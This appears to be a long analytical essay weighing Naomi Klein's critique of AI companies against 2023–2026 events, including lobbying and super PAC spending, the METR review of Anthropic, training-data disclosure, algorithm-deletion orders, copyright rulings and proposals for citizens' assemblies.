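METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, produced evidence that bears more directly on trust. In November it found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. From internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had let METR see those data, which a company determined to hide the truth would be unlikely to do. But it also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

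The record contradicts a strict version of Klein's claim, in which a company under commercial pressure never puts safety first, but it fits a weaker version rather well. The companies delayed or limited particular models, usually for weeks or months, and kept working on the next ones. They also decided for themselves when to delay or limit a model, using evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't see.

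### Who gains from the warnings

Three weeks after Klein's essay appeared, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that nobody had forced them to. Klein had been answering executives who expected things to work out, and the same people were now warning that AI might cause extinction while they continued to build it.

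The technology journalist Brian Merchant thinks these warnings are good for business. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, recalls that John McCarthy admitted inventing the term "artificial intelligence" to help fund a 1956 summer study. Merchant describes two competing stories about AI in September 2026. President Trump told the United Nations that AI was a source of American dominance which no "globalist scheme" should control, and renamed it "super intelligence". The AI companies' leaders were helping to spread the other story, that AI might soon exterminate humanity. Merchant judged that the extinction story was winning and left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Investors can easily conclude that a product capable of ending the world must be worth a great deal, and the public can easily conclude that only its makers know how to handle it.

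Some critics see the restricted release of Mythos the same way. *Capitalist Unrealism* (Katch, 2026) calls it the height of "doom marketing", the practice of attracting investors and the press with frightening claims about one's own product. But Epoch AI found a real jump in hacking ability, which is evidence that the release was not only marketing.

*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* replies to arguments like Merchant's. Private conversations and old statements suggest that the founders' fears are genuine, and the industry has mostly opposed regulation, which would be odd if the founders had invented the danger in order to be regulated. Altman was predicting the end of the world months before he co-founded OpenAI, although he added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Jacob Coxon, who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone within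 a decade, had already left Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about it, an omission that would make his warning ineffective as marketing.

Merchant's argument holds even if the fears are sincere, because an executive can believe a warning and still profit from it. Altman's remark about great companies fits Klein's closing point from 2023 better than anything she quoted at the time.

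### From escaping the state to merging with it

In 2023 Klein described "disruption" as companies moving faster than the state, but by February 2026 she thought they had joined it. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which Bender co-hosts, she said that the Trump administration was "best understood as a merger between big tech and Washington". She recalled that Google had once withdrawn from China over the treatment of dissidents, and said the companies now envied the Chinese industry's closeness to government. Her example was Emil Michael, formerly second in command at Uber, who as a Pentagon under secretary was bringing the companies' AI into the armed forces.

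She also argued that the companies have a legal motive to favor a government that weakens international law, since their executives may be liable for deaths if their software helps to choose military targets. Klein said that Washington imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations investigator, the day after Albanese's report named Google and Palantir among companies that could be legally complicit in genocide in Gaza. The sanctions actually came about a week after the report. That timing suggests a motive but does not prove one, and the United States gave Albanese's work with the International Criminal Court as its reason.

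In an interview with the AI Now Institute that month, Klein added the fossil fuel industry and called the result a "three-legged stool", in which each leg supports the others. Solar power had become cheaper than gas, and gas producers were losing the markets they had counted on. Trump could repeal climate rules, but he couldn't create new customers for gas. AI companies created that demand by building data centres. The state, including its police and armed forces, buys the AI.

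This explains why a government friendly to oil and gas might also want AI to grow, even without any plot between them. But the link between AI and oil and gas is weaker than Klein makes it sound, because data centres can use electricity from any source. A news item on the same podcast was about Amazon outbidding a public utility for a huge solar project in Oregon.

Anthropic is the hardest case for the merger thesis. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, less than three weeks after Klein's podcast, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* also recounts. A company that always puts money first would not have risked government business and more for two restrictions. Within hours of the designation,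 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A company can therefore refuse the government, but its refusal may change little when a competitor is ready to take its place.

Trump and the companies' leaders also disagreed in public about how dangerous AI was, but the practical result still suited the industry. Abramsky (2026), in *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?*, criticised the president that October for leaving the companies to supervise themselves despite warnings from inside the industry. "Alliance" would describe this relationship better than "merger", since the partners have kept separate interests and one can punish the other.

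### The technology strand of *End Times Fascism*

Klein and Astra Taylor, a writer and filmmaker, developed a larger theory that included this alliance, and first set it out in a Guardian essay in 2025. Castle (2025) quotes the essay's phrase "monstrous, supremacist survivalism". According to Democracy Now!'s *End Times Fascism* (2025), they were then describing billionaires who dreamed of escaping to bunkers or to space while helping to cause the crises they were fleeing. Their book, also called *End Times Fascism*, came out on 15 September 2026. It is about an alliance of religious fundamentalists, technology "accelerationists" and ethnonationalists who expect the shared world to collapse and believe that their own group will survive.

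Taylor told The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026) that the accelerationists delight in the possibility that a digital being might take over. In the same piece, Klein gave Altman as an example. She said he talks of summoning a digital god and reaching utopia, and that this story lets him cover the world with data centres and speed up the climate crisis on the way. In an interview with Alvarez (2026), *‘They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them’*, Taylor said that one of the signs of this fascism is executives who put the chance of their tools destroying humanity at 10 or 25 percent.

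This accusation differs from the one Klein made in 2023, when she said that nobody needs to want destruction in order to profit from it. That claim requires evidence only about money. To show that technology leaders accept or welcome collapse, she and Taylor need evidence about what those leaders believe, and their beliefs vary. An executive who signs a warning about extinction and asks the industry to slow down is inconsistent if he keeps building, but he isn't exulting in collapse. In the same interview Klein called fascism "capitalism's worst mood", so she still traces the danger to the economic system, but she now attributes much more of it to ideology.

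In *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, published in the Texas Observer, Lee (2026) thought the part on AI supported the book's thesis best. Lee said it describes companies racing to build AI and data centres, sacrificing jobs and a habitable planet for profit. That is largely Klein's argument of 2023, and it would hold even if no executive had thought about the apocalypse. Lee's main criticism was that the book fails to connect its various groups to the state and to Trump, which leaves readers unsure whom to resist.

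McManus's *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor’s End Times Fascism* is more favourable. It opens with Musk's posts about the extinction of Western civilisation and the investor Peter Thiel's talk of the Antichrist. McManus suspects that narcissism explains part of this, and credits Klein and Taylor with showing that such fantasies are also an ideology. Musk and Thiel fit Klein and Taylor's theory much better than Amodei does, and a theory of the whole industry has to account for all three.

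On the day Lee's review appeared, Klein (2026) drew her own connection to Trump in a Substack note. She wrote that the AI companies really had unleashed a killer monster and lost control of it, but that "the monster is human" and is the president of the United States. She called this a new theory, and had first tried it out the day before in an interview on Democracy Now!. Goodman (2026) opened that interview, *Modern-Day Fascism Isn’t a Rerun*, with Coxon's warning. The theory is a fair account of Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump and later fell out with him. But Anthropic did not put Trump in power, and he had tried to punish the company seven months earlier. If the companies can no longer control the president, Klein can't also treat his government as simply their instrument.

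## Regulation and corporate money, 2023 to 2026

If AI companies will not reliably restrain themselves, governments have to restrain them, but Klein's own account of government makes that seem unlikely. In her 2023 essay, she noted that the biggest technology companies had spent a record $70 million lobbying Washington in 2022, more than the oil and gas industry. She still asked for regulation, though she wrote that the companies' standard reply to any serious proposal was that it would hand the lead to China.

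### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying spending has grown since then. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the top technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, for the first time. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted only eight companies and found a total of $71 million, so comparisons with Klein's figure are rough. But Fortune (2026) also reports that Big Tech's lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020.

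Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six companies in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) ranked Meta first again in lobbying spending in the third quarter, with $5.9 million. The newer firms are increasing their spending faster. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

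The industry has also started spending heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. By early November, the AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

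That money came from two opposing networks. The larger, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

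The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $21.3 million on this one Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. His defeat was only a limited victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

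Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. In November she lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### The China argument

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call "If we slow down, China wins" the main American argument against binding regulation. It is a serious argument against a pause that only American companies observe, because the best Chinese models are some months behind and a long enough pause would let them catch up.

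Most of Klein's 2023 proposals did not involve a pause, however. A company loses little time by publishing a list of its training data. Since August 2023, China has itself required public generative AI services to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. The argument about competition with China is stronger against a rule requiring consent for every work used in training, because American firms would have to pay for licences while Chinese competitors might face looser enforcement.

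### Disclosure of training data

Klein took this remedy from an open letter by scholars of AI ethics, who wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data. A novelist who doesn't know that a company has copied her book can't sue over it or refuse permission for the next one. Researchers also need this information to trace a model's biases to their source.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, companies list the main datasets and the internet domains from which they took the most material, but not individual works. Our novelist can therefore learn that a company scraped a certain website and still not know whether the book was included. Since August 2026 the European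 Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Technology companies had lobbied for a delay, but so had European manufacturers and several governments, and the technical standards were late.

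California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to describe their datasets in general terms, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. The lawsuit suggests that the law burdens companies, but neither law stops anyone from using the data, and disclosure helps people who already have some other right to enforce.

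### Algorithm deletion

The harshest of Klein's remedies is algorithm deletion, in which a regulator orders a company to destroy both the data it obtained unlawfully and the models it built from that data. Klein cited two orders by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

The Cambridge Analytica case began with a personality quiz on Facebook. People who took it were told that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook identities, along with data about tens of millions of their friends. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used this data to train an algorithm that scored voters' personalities. In 2019 the FTC found that the company had deceived people and ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The company was already bankrupt, so the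 order mattered mainly as a precedent.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default. The company used their photos to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 settlement imposed no fine but required the company to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and the models trained on users' pictures. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The company said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photos.

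The FTC kept using the remedy after Klein's essay. In 2023 it ordered Amazon's Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos that Ring staff had improperly viewed. Later that year it told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy face-recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and barred it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. A 2024 order against the security software firm Avast covered products derived from people's browsing records.

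No comparable order against a leading chatbot maker is publicly known. The size of the companies may be one reason. Another is that the FTC would have a harder legal case to make. Everalbum broke a promise to its own customers, but OpenAI had promised nothing to the writers whose web pages it copied, so the FTC would have to argue that the copying was unfair.

Making a company delete a trained model would limit corporate power more than any fine, because the company would lose the product it sells. Engineers can't reliably remove one person's photographs or books from a trained model, so the company would have to train again without them. A company that expected this would check its data before training.

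### Consent and copyright

Klein wanted the law to require permission from the artists and writers whose work trains AI. Results in American courts have been mixed. The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement described earlier followed a June 2025 ruling by a San Francisco judge that the training itself was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for some unlicensed copying. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books and to destroy its pirated copies. By September 2026, Campaign Legal Center put the company's value at close to $1 trillion, so the payment was about 0.15 percent of that.

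Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence that its model hurt sales of their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Earlier that year, a Delaware court had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries published by Thomson Reuters to build a competing research tool.

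European courts were also divided. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, a London court ruled that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

Warner Music's November 2025 settlement with the song generator Suno went further than payment. Suno said it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Warner, which has a large catalogue, had obtained something close to algorithm deletion through private bargaining.

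The Suno deal also illustrates an objection from Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he argues that expanding copyright won't save anyone from ChatGPT, and looks to workers' rights and public power instead. *Chokepoint Capitalism*, his earlier book with Rebecca Giblin, explains that a few large publishers, labels and studios control artists' access to an audience, so they can demand any new right as a condition of the contract. The artist then signs away the right to refuse AI training, and the label sells it to an AI company. Doctorow is probably right about artists with little bargaining power. Klein's demand for consent needs a second rule that stops employers and publishers from making consent a condition of a contract.

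### Refusal

A union contract can also set such a rule. The Writers Guild of America went on strike six days before Klein's essay appeared, and its September 2023 agreement barred Hollywood studios from making writers use AI. The studios also had to tell writers when material they were given came from AI, and could not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. These terms gave writers some control over how AI was used in their work, but they cover only members of one strong union, and most people whose words trained the models have no union.

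Workers inside the AI companies have more leverage over the models. Landemore notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Their petition is a much weaker step than refusing to work. Consumers have hardly refused to use AI, since ChatGPT and Gemini have each passed a billion users.

Klein claimed in 2023 that governments could regulate the chatbots of the time "out of existence". This was legally plausible. Companies had trained those systems on material gathered without permission, and a legislature could have required consent and ordered the deletion of any model built without it. Such rules would have delayed chatbots and changed who got paid for them, but some would have returned. In 2025 researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI trained a small language model only on public-domain and openly licensed text,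 and it performed about as well as early Meta models of similar size.

### Washington and the states in late 2026

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from his budget bill. In December he issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and during the midterms Leading the Future was still campaigning for Congress to pass a national rulebook. Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

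Others want to go much further than Klein proposed in 2023. On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already announced a bill with the same aims. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which would make Sanders's treaty harder to reach. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

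Trump and Xi met later that month. Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" that their governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments did not agree to pause anything.

Voters had more effect locally. On the night Graham lost in South Carolina, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center had found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

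### Klein's demands in 2026

Klein now calls for a "disarmament movement" that would cover weapons, technology and wealth together. This follows from her view that the AI companies have merged with the state. If the same few people own the models, sell them to the armed forces and pay for election campaigns, a rule about any one of these leaves their power in the other two intact. Disarmament is also much harder to legislate than algorithm deletion, because there is no clear definition of what it means to disarm a fortune. A wealth tax or a ban on particular weapons would at least give the movement a specific measure to vote for.

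Klein wants smaller, specialised AI systems instead of ever larger general models, with public money for research. Size matters to her argument because, as the AI Now Institute explains, the "bigger-is-better" approach suits the dominant firms, which control most of the computing power, data and talent it requires. A university can afford to build a model that reads medical scans, and can then decide who uses it. However, some of the most impressive results of 2026, such as OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem, came from enormous general systems, and a country that chose only small ones would have to do without some results like these.

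In October 2026 Klein spoke at the People's AI Assembly with Mayor Mamdani of New York and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it issued the Ring, Rite Aid and Avast orders. Talking to Democracy Now! that month, Klein described opposition to AI, including local campaigns against data centres, as "a resistance to oligarch power".

In the same interview, Astra Taylor warned that the AI boom could end in a crash like the one in 2008. She pointed to "circular" financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases, so trouble at one spreads to the rest. She said that if the crash comes, she and Klein want people to demand "a real renovation, transformation, of our public services", as Americans did in the New Deal of the 1930s.

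This reverses the shock doctrine, because the left is the side with its plans ready. But the 2008 crash also discredited a powerful industry, and governments rescued the banks, and many later cut public services. An AI crash could easily end the same way.

### Pressure from below

Klein looks to pressure from below to get her rules passed by governments that might otherwise do what their donors want. She told Alvarez that fascism surges when capitalism faces both a crisis and a threat from below, meaning a chance that people will respond to the crisis with systemic change. On this view, the industry spends so much because that pressure could succeed.

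The elections of 2026 partly support her view. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is also hard to explain if money simply controls Congress.

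But Leading the Future kept spending. It put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a donation won't change the result but may well earn the winner's goodwill. Lobbyists will be talking to those winners for years after the election. Data centres are unusually easy to oppose, because people can see them, hear them and notice their effect on electricity bills, and a ballot measure lets voters decide without going through a legislator. Even then, the company can build in another county. There has been no ballot on training-data summaries. Money seems to have the most influence on issues that few voters follow, and those include most of Klein's 2023 remedies.

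Her four remedies also did not address campaign money. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of donors, real separation between super PACs and candidates, and eventually an end to the rules that let corporations and billionaires spend without limit. Those reforms would address the obstacle Klein named, but politicians who benefit from the current rules would have to vote for them.

Another worry is regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Eight days after Klein's essay appeared, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. An expensive licence could protect the largest firms, such as OpenAI, from small competitors that might not be able to afford the lawyers. A consent rule could have the same effect if only the largest firms could pay for the data. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small companies. California's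 2025 safety law, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exemptions still don't stop a large company from trying to influence its regulator. Capture is less of a concern with deletion orders, since a firm that gathered its data lawfully has nothing to delete.

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity, to help set the pace of the most advanced AI, which would take part of that decision away from companies and governments. Its members would have no campaigns to fund, so money could not reach them through campaign donations, as it does politicians.

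Landemore and Tang base the proposal on the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down is worth 4 to a country if its rival also slows and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 2 either way. Slowing down is then the better choice for any country that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Each country needs assurance that the other will slow down, which requires inspection and a witness that both believe. Landemore and Tang think evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own standards cannot be that witness.

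Much of the argument depends on the numbers. If a government values getting ahead alone at 5, it will race even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, so no assembly can change its mind through reassurance. The leaders of both countries would first have to believe that the race is dangerous to themselves.
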